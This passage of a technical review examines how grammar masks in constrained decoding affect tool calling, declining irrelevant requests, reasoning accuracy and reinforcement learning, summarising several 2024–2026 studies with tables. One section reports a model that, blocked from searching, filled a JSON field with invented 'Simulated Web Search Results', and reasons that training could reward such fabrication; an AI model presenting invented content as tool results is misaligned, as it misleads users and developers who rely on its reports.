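The gate alone added about 2 points over ToolRL on each benchmark. The large gain on API-Bank appeared only when Liu, Yin and colleagues combined the gate with the curriculum, and it came mostly from the third of the benchmark's three levels. The API-Bank gain also depended on the model. *MATCH* beat ToolRL by about 1 point on Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and by 6.5 points on Llama 3.2 3B.

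Small differences in BFCL scores may be due to chance. Liu, Qian and colleagues ran the benchmark with ten random seeds and found that scores on multi-turn conversations could shift by up to about 3 points. *MATCH* leads ToolSample by 2.6 points overall and by 4.1 on multi-turn tasks, but its tables give a single figure for each setting, so they don't show how much the scores vary between runs.

Changing the prompt can improve scores more than training does. With the default BFCL prompt, Qwen3-4B scored 22.7 on multi-turn tasks. Liu, Qian and colleagues raised this to 37.2 without any training by adding a few instructions, such as to check each tool's required fields and to stop once the request is complete. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 39.4. The benefit of training was clearer on another benchmark, ACEBench, where it raised the overall score from 65.4 to 77.5 under the default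 prompt.

Liu, Qian and colleagues also found that, at any given point in training, the model learned from only about 20 percent of prompts. For most of the others, every rollout was already correct, so all the advantages were zero. They skipped prompts that the model had solved completely in the previous one or two epochs, and updated the model only on the rollouts with the most contrasting rewards. Training then reached the same performance 1.7 times as fast on single requests and 2.6 times as fast on conversations.

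Liu, Qian and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty during this training by its entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. Entropy was much higher in the model's reasoning than in its tool calls. This fits the finding that the form of a call is largely predictable, though a call with low entropy can still be wrong.

None of the three papers describes a grammar mask during training, which would have made their format rewards largely redundant.

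### Learning when not to call

A model with tools also has to recognize when none of them fits. The training for *MATCH* used only examples that require a call, so the model was never directly rewarded for declining. The share of irrelevant requests it recognized on BFCL still rose from 62.66 to 80.39 percent, whereas supervised training on 400 examples reduced it to 8.11 percent.

A mask can change whether a model calls a tool, even if it allows the model to decline. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) gave small Qwen3 models (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters) a list of ten tools and asked them, in English and Korean, to name the right one or answer "None". The right tool was missing from the list in half of the 400 test items. Lee compared free generation, generation that stopped after one line, and one-line generation under a mask that allowed only the ten names and "None".

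Compared with free generation, the mask helped the models choose the right tool in all six combinations of model and language. But it reduced the share of correct "None" answers in four of them, by up to 29.5 percentage points, and gave no clear improvement in the other two.

This kind of mask also stops generation after one line, which caused some of this change. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping after one line lowered the share of correct "None" answers by 20.0 points, and then adding the mask raised it by 19.5, so comparing only masked and free generation would have shown almost no effect. In English, adding the mask to one-line answers reduced the same model's correct "None" answers from 59.0 to 35.5 percent and raised its correct tool choices from 16.5 to 43.0 percent.

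The mask corrected 698 answers where the model should have declined. In 545 of these, the unmasked output contained no readable answer. Lee therefore concludes that the mask mostly repaired the form of the output and did not improve the model's judgment.

Lee also recorded the valid mass, which is the probability the model gave to allowed first tokens. Below roughly 0.52, a lower valid mass went with greater harm to the answer from the mask, but above that point its size did not predict the harm. The breakpoint is uncertain, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.68, but the result suggests developers could log the first token's valid mass to find requests where a mask is likely to change the decision.

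All of these models were small, and Lee did not train them. The mask always allowed "None" as an answer, so reinforcement learning under it could still sample and reward that answer. A mask that lists only tool names would prevent the model from sampling "None".

### When a response schema blocks every call

The opposite failure occurs when a developer applies a schema to the final answer and the mask makes tool calls impossible. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) describes this failure in a company's system for handling trade inquiries. The model was supposed to search the web and return its findings as JSON, but with the schema switched on, it returned well-formed JSON without searching.

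They reproduced the problem under three conditions: tools without a schema, tools with a schema, and a schema without tools. The main test used a request from a lighting importer, with instructions to research the buyer on the web and look up product standards in a knowledge base. The schema required four fields, including the buyer's background and a list of key findings. Each model had five attempts per condition.

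The six open-weight models were four Qwen models with 35 to 397 billion parameters, GPT-OSS-20B and Nemotron 3 Super. All six called a tool in every attempt without the schema and in no attempt with it. The only proprietary model, GPT-5.4-mini, called a tool in every attempt under both conditions.

To find the cause, Li, Zhang and Lv traced a request through SGLang, an inference engine that uses XGrammar to compile the schema. A Qwen model starts a tool call with a tag that begins with an angle bracket. The schema requires the answer to start with an opening brace, so the mask blocks the tag however high its probability.

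A JSON string can contain an angle bracket, so the paper's claim that the grammar forbids one at every position is too broad. The grammar still prevents the tool call, because a tag inside a string is part of the answer's text and comes after the model has begun its final response.

The 35-billion-parameter Qwen model also produced no calls in more than 200 further queries. This result and the mechanical explanation strengthen evidence that would otherwise be weak, since it comes from five attempts at a single prompt. The trace covers only the Qwen call format, so the same cause is likely but less certain for GPT-OSS-20B and Nemotron 3 Super.

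Several attempted fixes failed. Schemas with one to three fields had the same effect as the production schema with over 20. Instructions to use a tool did not help, whether in the system prompt or the user's message, and neither did the setting that is supposed to require a tool call. The vLLM engine produced the same result as SGLang. Li, Zhang and Lv interpret this as evidence that the model is responsible, but both engines used XGrammar in these tests, so they probably applied the same mask.

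Li, Zhang and Lv also suggest that models may prioritize the schema over the need to act. Some outputs contained a field stating that a search was necessary, which suggests that the model had identified the need, but no search took place. The mask already explains the missing call. To test whether the model also prioritizes the schema, researchers could describe the schema in the prompt without applying the mask.

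The resulting answers could be misleading. GPT-OSS-20B mostly returned empty fields, which a program can detect, but Qwen3.5-122B sometimes filled the field for the buyer's background with "Simulated Web Search Results". Such an answer passes the schema check even though its content is invented.

### What happens if the mask is on during training

Li, Zhang and Lv also tested two versions of a model after further training, one with GRPO on 200 samples and the other with supervised training on 6,000. Neither called tools when the schema was enforced. Training could not have changed this, because the mask acts after the model computes its logits. The test therefore doesn't show how GRPO affected the model's own tendency to call tools.

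These experiments did not measure the effects of using such a mask during reinforcement learning, so what follows is an inference from the update rule. A call that the model never samples cannot earn a reward. If a model opens a tool call in only 5 percent of its unmasked rollouts, about a third of groups of eight rollouts still contain at least one call, so the model has a chance to learn that calling the tool helps. With the response schema enforced, no group contains a call, even if the model would otherwise call the tool every time.

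If the reward requires information from the tool, all eight rollouts fail and their advantages are zero. Their scores can still differ if the reward measures how complete or plausible the answer looks, and training then reinforces the rollouts with the most convincing invented content. In that case, the mask would have caused training to reward fabrication, which unmasked training could have avoided.

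The tool-call tag is blocked at a prefix that all rollouts share, so in a plain group-based update, neither kind of masking produces a net gradient on the tag's logit. The model could still become less likely to call tools, because reinforcing its answers changes parameters that also affect the tag's probability. A developer would have to remove the schema and count the calls to find out.

The same reasoning applies to a mask that forces a call in every rollout. The model then never samples a direct answer, so it can't learn when one would have been better.

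### Masks that apply only inside the call

A narrower mask avoids much of this problem. XGrammar-2, an engine by Li, Dong and colleagues, applies a grammar only after the model writes a registered tag. It allows free text again once the call is complete, so the model can make another call.

During training, this leaves the decision to call a tool unmasked. Some rollouts can call one and others can answer directly, so the two choices can earn different rewards. The model also has to write the opening tag unaided. If it misspells the tag, the engine finds no match and the attempted call remains ordinary text, which presumably earns less. If the tag includes the tool's name, as in the example from Li, Dong and colleagues, the model has to produce a registered name too.

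The mask still applies to the arguments, so the model gets no direct feedback on errors in their JSON. This may be acceptable for models that already write valid JSON nearly every time. It is riskier for a model like Llama 3.2 3B, which failed to produce valid JSON more than a quarter of the time in tests by Paprunia and colleagues.

If the final answer must also follow a schema, a grammar that constrains only the tool calls is not enough. One solution is a grammar that allows each response to start with either a tool call or the final JSON object. Li, Zhang and Lv propose this as a direction for inference engines, but they tested a two-pass method. In the first pass, the model can call tools without a schema. In the second, tools are disabled, and the model receives the tool results and must answer in the schema.

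In their production system, this raised the share of sessions with tool calls from 0 to 100 percent, with five to eight calls per session, and the JSON remained valid. It requires at least one extra run of the model, which must reread the original request along with the results. A training program could split its rollouts the same way, so that the reward still covers the choice of tools while the mask affects only the final answer.

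### Training and enforcement together

Commercial developers have combined training with enforcement for some time. When OpenAI introduced Structured Outputs in August 2024, it reported that an older GPT-4 model scored below 40 percent on its own test of complex schemas, while a newly trained version of GPT-4o scored 93 percent, or 100 percent with constrained decoding. Training therefore accounted for most of the improvement, and constrained decoding removed the remaining format errors, though these models are now two years old.

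The Chinese company Moonshot AI took a similar approach with Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025. The model's technical report describes a constrained-decoding component called the enforcer, which turns on when the model opens a section of tool calls and makes each call follow the required template and the tool's schema. Because the constraint begins only then, the model can still answer without a tool.

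Neither developer specifies in its account whether the constraint was active while the model generated rollouts for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's score of 93 percent shows that its model had learned to produce much of the format without needing the mask, but it doesn't show whether training used one.

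## Whether format restrictions weaken reasoning

A mask that forces a response to open with a brace can suppress reasoning, just as it can suppress a tool call. Language models solve many problems more reliably if they first write out intermediate steps (chain of thought). A format that leaves no room for those steps could make answers valid but less often correct. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about the size and cause of this loss of accuracy. The cause matters for reinforcement learning because it determines which part of each rollout a mask should cover.

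### The first measured losses

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with three ways of getting structured output. JSON mode is a setting that makes a model service return JSON, and the researchers assumed it works by masking tokens. Format instructions describe the schema in the prompt but don't block any tokens. With conversion, the model answers in ordinary language and then rewrites its answer in the required format. The schemas had only two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer.

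The table shows three of their tasks. GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems, Last Letter asks the model to join the last letters of several names, and DDXPlus asks it to choose one of 49 diagnoses for a patient. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model and task | Free text | JSON instructions | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GSM8K | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
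| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Last Letter | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Last Letter | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, Last Letter | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, DDXPlus | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, DDXPlus | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, DDXPlus | 12.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |

For most models, answering in free text and then converting the answer to the required format was nearly as accurate as free text alone. Tam and colleagues concluded that stricter formats generally harm reasoning more, but that they help classification by narrowing the choice of answers.

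The results in "Let Me Speak Freely?" only partly support its claim that stricter format restrictions weaken reasoning more. Llama did better on GSM8K in JSON mode than with format instructions alone, and Gemini did better on Last Letter with JSON instructions than with free text. OpenAI's Structured Outputs enforces a full schema, so it is stricter than JSON mode, but GPT-4o-mini scored 91.7 percent on GSM8K with it, compared with 87.0 percent in JSON mode and 94.6 percent in free text. On Last Letter, the model scored 86.1 percent with the enforced schema and 83.1 percent in free text.

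### Which criticisms hold

Kurt replied later that year in *Say What You Mean*, on behalf of .txt, the company behind the Outlines library. The company has a commercial interest in constrained decoding, but its main criticism of the prompts is correct. One of the JSON-mode prompts for Llama included the instruction that the model "must use the tool" but didn't describe a tool, mention JSON or list the fields.

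Kurt wrote a clearer prompt with a worked example and ran Llama 3 8B on that prompt with and without a mask. With the mask, accuracy rose from 77 to 78 percent on GSM8K, from 73 to 77 percent on Last Letter, and from 41 to 44 percent on Shuffled Objects, where the model has to track objects through a series of swaps. The mask evidently did no harm here. The results are weaker evidence for Kurt's claim that the mask improves performance, since the 4-point gain on Last Letter is six of 150 questions.

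Kurt also criticizes the use of a second language model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract the answers. For one set of Llama's recorded free-text responses to Last Letter, accuracy was 57 percent when Claude extracted the answers and 61 percent when a few handwritten search patterns did. A better parser would therefore have raised the free-text score and widened the gap that Kurt disputes. A single strict pattern gave only 35 percent, which is a good practical reason to enforce the format but doesn't show that the format leaves reasoning intact.

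Tam and colleagues found that every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo on Last Letter put the answer before the reasoning, which is the strongest objection to their own JSON-mode results. The model couldn't use that reasoning to reach its answer, so its score of 1.8 percent is weak evidence of how it would perform if the JSON put the reasoning first. Kurt adds that JSON mode doesn't guarantee its output and isn't strict constrained decoding, so these scores may not reflect the effect of masking at all.

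Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, checked whether Kurt's findings held for another model. On two of the tasks, Kurt's unmasked runs still asked for JSON, so the comparison measured the effect of the mask but not of the format. Castillo rewrote those prompts to request ordinary text, and Llama 3 8B still performed about equally well with and without an enforced structure. GPT-4o-mini also showed no clear loss on GSM8K or Last Letter.

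On Shuffled Objects, however, GPT-4o-mini scored 95.1 percent in free text and 89.8 percent with an enforced schema. With three worked examples in the prompt, its score fell from 92.7 to 65.9 percent when the schema was enforced. Better prompts had removed the loss for another model but not for GPT-4o-mini, so Kurt's conclusion that structured generation does not hurt performance was too broad.

### No room to reason before the answer

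*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why an answer-only format can make some problems unsolvable. One example is deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. If the grammar permits only a 0 or a 1, the model has to decide in a single step. In one step, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do only as much computation as a circuit of fixed depth. No such circuit can solve the route problem for networks of every size, unless two complexity classes that most theorists consider different are equal.

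This limit disappears if the model can write intermediate steps, because for any given procedure, some transformer can carry it out one step per token. The proof of the limit covers only grammars with a finite number of outputs, and it concerns inputs of unlimited size. It doesn't predict how many ordinary word problems a particular model will get wrong.

The remedy is to extend the answer grammar $G$ with a part $R$ for reasoning:

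$$G_a \to R\,G$$

In practice, CRANE leaves the model unmasked until it writes an opening marker, such as `<<`. It applies the grammar until the closing marker `>>` and then lifts it, so the model can also write formulas in the middle of its reasoning. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which replaces the names and numbers in math problems with variables and asks for a formula. These are averages over their nine models, in percent:

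| Method | Correct | Parses |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, no mask | 27.0 | 86.0 |
| No reasoning, mask throughout | 28.3 | 96.2 |
| Reasoning, no mask | 31.6 | 88.9 |
| Reasoning, mask only on formulas (CRANE) | 36.7 | 93.7 |

The masked models could not write out their reasoning, which made them less accurate than unmasked models that could. The mask itself did not cause the loss, because the masked models were slightly more accurate than unmasked models that also answered without reasoning. CRANE restored the reasoning and added another 5 points. Some of that gain came from fewer syntax errors, and some may have come from an extra rule that formulas can use only the variables in the problem.

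*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) gives a clear example from a larger model, GPT-4o, tested on MATH-Hard, a set of 100 competition problems from the hardest level of a standard benchmark. GPT-4o solved 56.3 percent in free text but only 17.0 percent when the prompt asked for JSON with just an answer. Adding a reasoning field raised its score to 58.7 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini lost little or nothing with the answer-only format, perhaps because Fan used no grammar mask, so these models could still reason before writing the JSON.

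The largest drop was on MATH-Hard, where GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 60 percent to 10 percent when a programming interface forced it to submit its answer as a function call. When the call was optional, GPT-4o-mini used it in only 8 of 100 responses and scored 57 percent. GPT-4o wrote both text and a call in 70 of 100 responses and also scored 57 percent.

Fan attributes the collapse to the missing reasoning, since the forced responses contained only the arguments of the call. But those responses had a median length of 328 tokens, so the model wrote more than a bare number. The experiment doesn't separate the lack of free reasoning from the difficulty of writing mathematics inside function arguments.

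Letting a model reason inside the format does not always prevent a drop in performance. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) tested small models on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a given passage. They enforced a JSON object with an answer field, then added an explanation field before it. Llama 3 8B Instruct's score fell only from 72.7 to 70.5 percent, but Mistral 7B Instruct's fell from 73.7 to 37.3 percent. SQuAD responses were limited to 64 tokens. If that limit also applied with the extra field, many responses may have been cut off before the answer.

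### Long format instructions

A format can also reduce accuracy without any mask, because the prompt asks the model to do more. Fan used four prompts to separate the effect of the request's length from that of its format. The shortest (82 characters) asked the model to think step by step. A detailed prose prompt (1,280 characters) asked for items such as the known values, the approach and checked steps. The JSON and XML prompts (1,774 and 1,625 characters) asked for the same information in a nested schema.

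These are the percentages of correct answers on MATH-Hard, mostly averaged over three runs:

| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | JSON | XML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | – | 44.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 | 34.3 |

GPT-4o-mini's score fell about 9 points with the longer request and another 19 with JSON. It fell equally with XML, which suggests that JSON's particular punctuation was not the problem. On the easier problems in GSM8K, JSON changed no model's score by more than 4 points.

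Truncation explains most of Haiku's 36-point drop under JSON. Haiku reached the 2,048-token limit in 49 of 100 JSON responses. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it scored 84.0 percent, which is 4.7 points below its score with the short prompt and above its score with detailed prose. Haiku tends to write long solutions. On the problems that Haiku and Sonnet both solved in free text, Haiku used a median of 665 tokens, compared with 94 for Sonnet. Truncation can't explain GPT-4o-mini's loss, because that model never reached the limit and raising the limit barely changed its score.

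Fan proposes that a model near its limits must split its capacity between solving the problem and following the format. The GPT-4o-mini results fit this explanation, but the evidence that format doesn't affect strong models is weaker. In a separate comparison, Sonnet scored 93.0 percent with the long JSON prompt, but only 60 and 63 percent in two later repeats. Its scores with the short prompt and simpler schemas stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service and keeps the original figure. Even if the format effect appears only in some versions of the service, it would still affect people using those versions.

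Simpler schemas did much less harm. With a 117-character prompt that requested JSON with one reasoning field, three of the four models scored slightly higher than in free text, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.7 points lower. With the API's JSON mode, which required valid JSON but no particular fields, GPT-4o-mini scored 51 percent, compared with 60 percent in free text and 34 percent with the long JSON prompt. The 9-point difference from free text was not statistically significant.

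Fan also tried delayed formatting, in which the model solves the problem freely and then writes the JSON. These are again percentages on MATH-Hard, from separate runs with slightly different baselines:

| Model | Free text | JSON while reasoning | JSON after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0 | 54.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o | 53.0 | 42.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6 | 37.4 | 56.7 |

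Delaying the format recovered about 80 percent of Haiku's loss and 87 percent of GPT-4o-mini's, and GPT-4o did better with the delayed format than in free text. The delayed prompt, at 522 characters, was also much shorter than the JSON prompt, so some of the recovery may have come from simpler instructions.

Limited evidence suggests that format restrictions weaken reasoning in stronger models. With JSON output, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 96.2 to 91.0 percent on 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and by 4 points on graduate-level science questions. Neither change was statistically significant. When Opus could use extended thinking, a separate phase of reasoning before its answer, its AIME score with JSON rose to 94.7 percent. Opus 4.7 is the strongest model in any of these experiments, so they provide little evidence about more recent models.

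Fan's review of other work also suggests that the effect varies with the model and task. Fan reports that *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios, while *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) found that strict schema enforcement reduced the accuracy of small models by up to 8.7 points.

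### Improbable tokens forced by the mask

A mask can make the model continue from text that it would almost never have written. Suppose a model wants to begin with "The answer is" but the grammar requires a brace. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Structured Generation in LLMs*, argue that such steps push the model towards wrong answers. They measure the effect by the KL divergence between the masked distribution $q$ and the unmasked distribution $p$, which depends only on the valid mass $Z_t$ at each step:

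$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{1}{Z_t}\right]$$

An opening brace with a probability of 0.001 adds about 6.9 to this sum, but every valid output begins with that brace, so forcing it does not change the relative probabilities of valid outputs. A corrected sampler, which aims for the conditional distribution, would produce the same brace. The loss in reasoning quality must therefore come from what the model does next, as it continues a kind of text it was unlikely to produce. Giving the model better context might fix this, but better sampling can't.

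Reddy and colleagues also bound the loss in score by $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Once the KL divergence exceeds 2, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative. A single brace like the one above is enough to push the divergence past 2, so the support for their method comes from the experiments.

The method lets the model write an unconstrained draft, then generates the masked output with the draft in its context. If the draft already contains the solution, the model should find it more natural to continue with the required format. An answer on GSM8K counted only if it was correct and fitted the schema. The figures are percentages:

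| Model | JSON prompt with examples, no mask | Mask | Draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.8 | 15.2 | 39.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 48.2 | 49.4 | 73.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 71.8 | 73.2 | 84.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.3 | 81.6 | 91.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.2 | 80.9 | 83.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 90.5 | 86.4 | 95.2 |

Drafting helped every model, especially the small ones. Averaged over several models, a single draft followed by one masked output scored 78 percent on GSM8K, compared with 73 percent for a majority vote over 13 masked outputs.

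A draft gives the model room to reason and also makes the format more likely, so these gains don't prove that improbable tokens caused the original loss. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving the model a draft that introduces the format but contains no reasoning. The 2026 paper *Thinking Before Constraining* similarly lets the model generate freely before applying a constraint, and revisits tasks on which Tam and colleagues found losses.

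Schall and de Melo provide better evidence for the role of context. They applied the same JSON mask with two kinds of prompt. The base version of Mistral 7B scored 71.5 percent on SQuAD when the prompt described the format, but 4.6 percent when the prompt was written for free text. The instruction-tuned version fell only from 73.7 to 70.9 percent. Phi-3 improved from 63.2 to 70.0 percent, so a mismatched prompt does not always lower scores.

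Schall and de Melo conclude that base models often benefit from constrained decoding, while instruction-tuned models often perform worse with it. On SQuAD, the pattern is clear only for the tuned models. All six scored lower with JSON than with free text, by an average of 8.3 points. Of the five base models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B improved, but the other three lost between 17 and 34 points. The scoring also favours free text, because an answer counts as correct if the right phrase appears anywhere in the response, and a longer response has more chances to include it.

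They suggest that the tuned models lose accuracy because the format forces them into less probable wording. When only the free-text answer was correct, the models gave the first token of the answer a lower probability under JSON. However, this sample includes only cases where the JSON answer was wrong, and we would expect a model to be less confident in those cases anyway. The comparison is consistent with their explanation but doesn't show that the mask caused the errors.

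### Answers that do not parse

Parsing errors can make a model appear worse at reasoning than it is. In tests by Tam and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.5 percent on GSM8K in free text and 23.4 percent with JSON instructions, but 60 percent of its JSON responses had parsing errors. If all of these were marked wrong, but their content was correct as often as its free-text answers, its JSON score would have been about 75 percent without the errors. Parsing errors explain almost none of the 42 points that Llama 3 8B lost on Last Letter, because only 0.15 percent of its JSON responses had them.

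The scoring method can also hide errors that would matter in a product. Fan reports no parsing failures, but when the scoring program could not read the JSON, it took the last number in the response. It could therefore score Haiku's truncated responses, which software that requires complete JSON would have rejected.

A mask can raise accuracy when syntax errors are common. Banerjee and colleagues tested models on FOLIO, where the task is to translate short arguments into formulas for a logic program. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned without constraints, 57.1 percent of its outputs compiled and 32.0 percent were correct. With a grammar that allowed reasoning in comments, 86.2 percent compiled and 39.4 percent were correct. CRANE raised accuracy to 46.3 percent with almost the same share compiling, so both valid syntax and unconstrained reasoning helped.

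### Placing a mask during reinforcement learning

None of these experiments trained models under the formats, so their implications for reinforcement learning are inferences. The clearest is that a mask that leaves no room to reason would make training less effective. Suppose a model solves 17 percent of problems without reasoning and 56 percent with it, like GPT-4o on MATH-Hard, and that all problems are equally hard. Without reasoning, 23 percent of groups of eight rollouts would contain no correct answer to learn from, compared with about 0.1 percent with reasoning. Even in groups with a correct answer, training couldn't reward useful reasoning under the mask because no rollout would contain any.

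A mask that starts after a marker, as in CRANE, leaves the reasoning before the marker unconstrained. Similarly, a mask that applies only inside a tool call doesn't constrain the decision to make the call. If the reasoning has to be inside the JSON, the grammar should require the reasoning field before the answer and allow enough space for it. Kurt limited this field to 250 characters for the Last Letter task. The same limit during training on harder problems would prevent the model from learning longer solutions.

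Long format instructions are a separate problem, because moving the mask does not shorten them. The developer can remove unnecessary fields or split each rollout into an unconstrained solution and a formatted answer. Removing the format description and relying on the mask is riskier, as the result for the Mistral base model shows. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to work with a shorter prompt.

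The token limit needs to allow for the tokens that the format adds. With Haiku's original limit on MATH-Hard, almost half the JSON rollouts would have been cut off. If those rollouts received no reward, training could favour shorter reasoning even on problems that need more of it. An ordinary mask can't prevent this, although a budget-aware one would at least complete the output.

Drafting before the masked output could make training more accurate. If the draft raises the probability of the opening brace from 0.05 to 0.95, that step would multiply the weight TRL can give the rollout by 0.95 instead of 0.05. The reward for the final answer could then also train the reasoning in the draft at nearly full strength. Reddy and colleagues did not train their models, so this benefit is still a prediction.

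Parsing errors are the one cause of lost accuracy that a mask removes directly, although the model then gets no direct feedback on them.

These studies leave open whether training under a format can remove the loss in reasoning. Schall and de Melo recommend building constrained decoding into training but leave the experiment to future work. GrammarRL's tasks did not require multi-step reasoning, so its gains don't settle the question. A direct test would be to train the same model on mathematics problems with and without a mask, then measure its accuracy in both JSON and free text. The results would need to include both scores, because the gap between them could also close if the model became worse at reasoning in free text.
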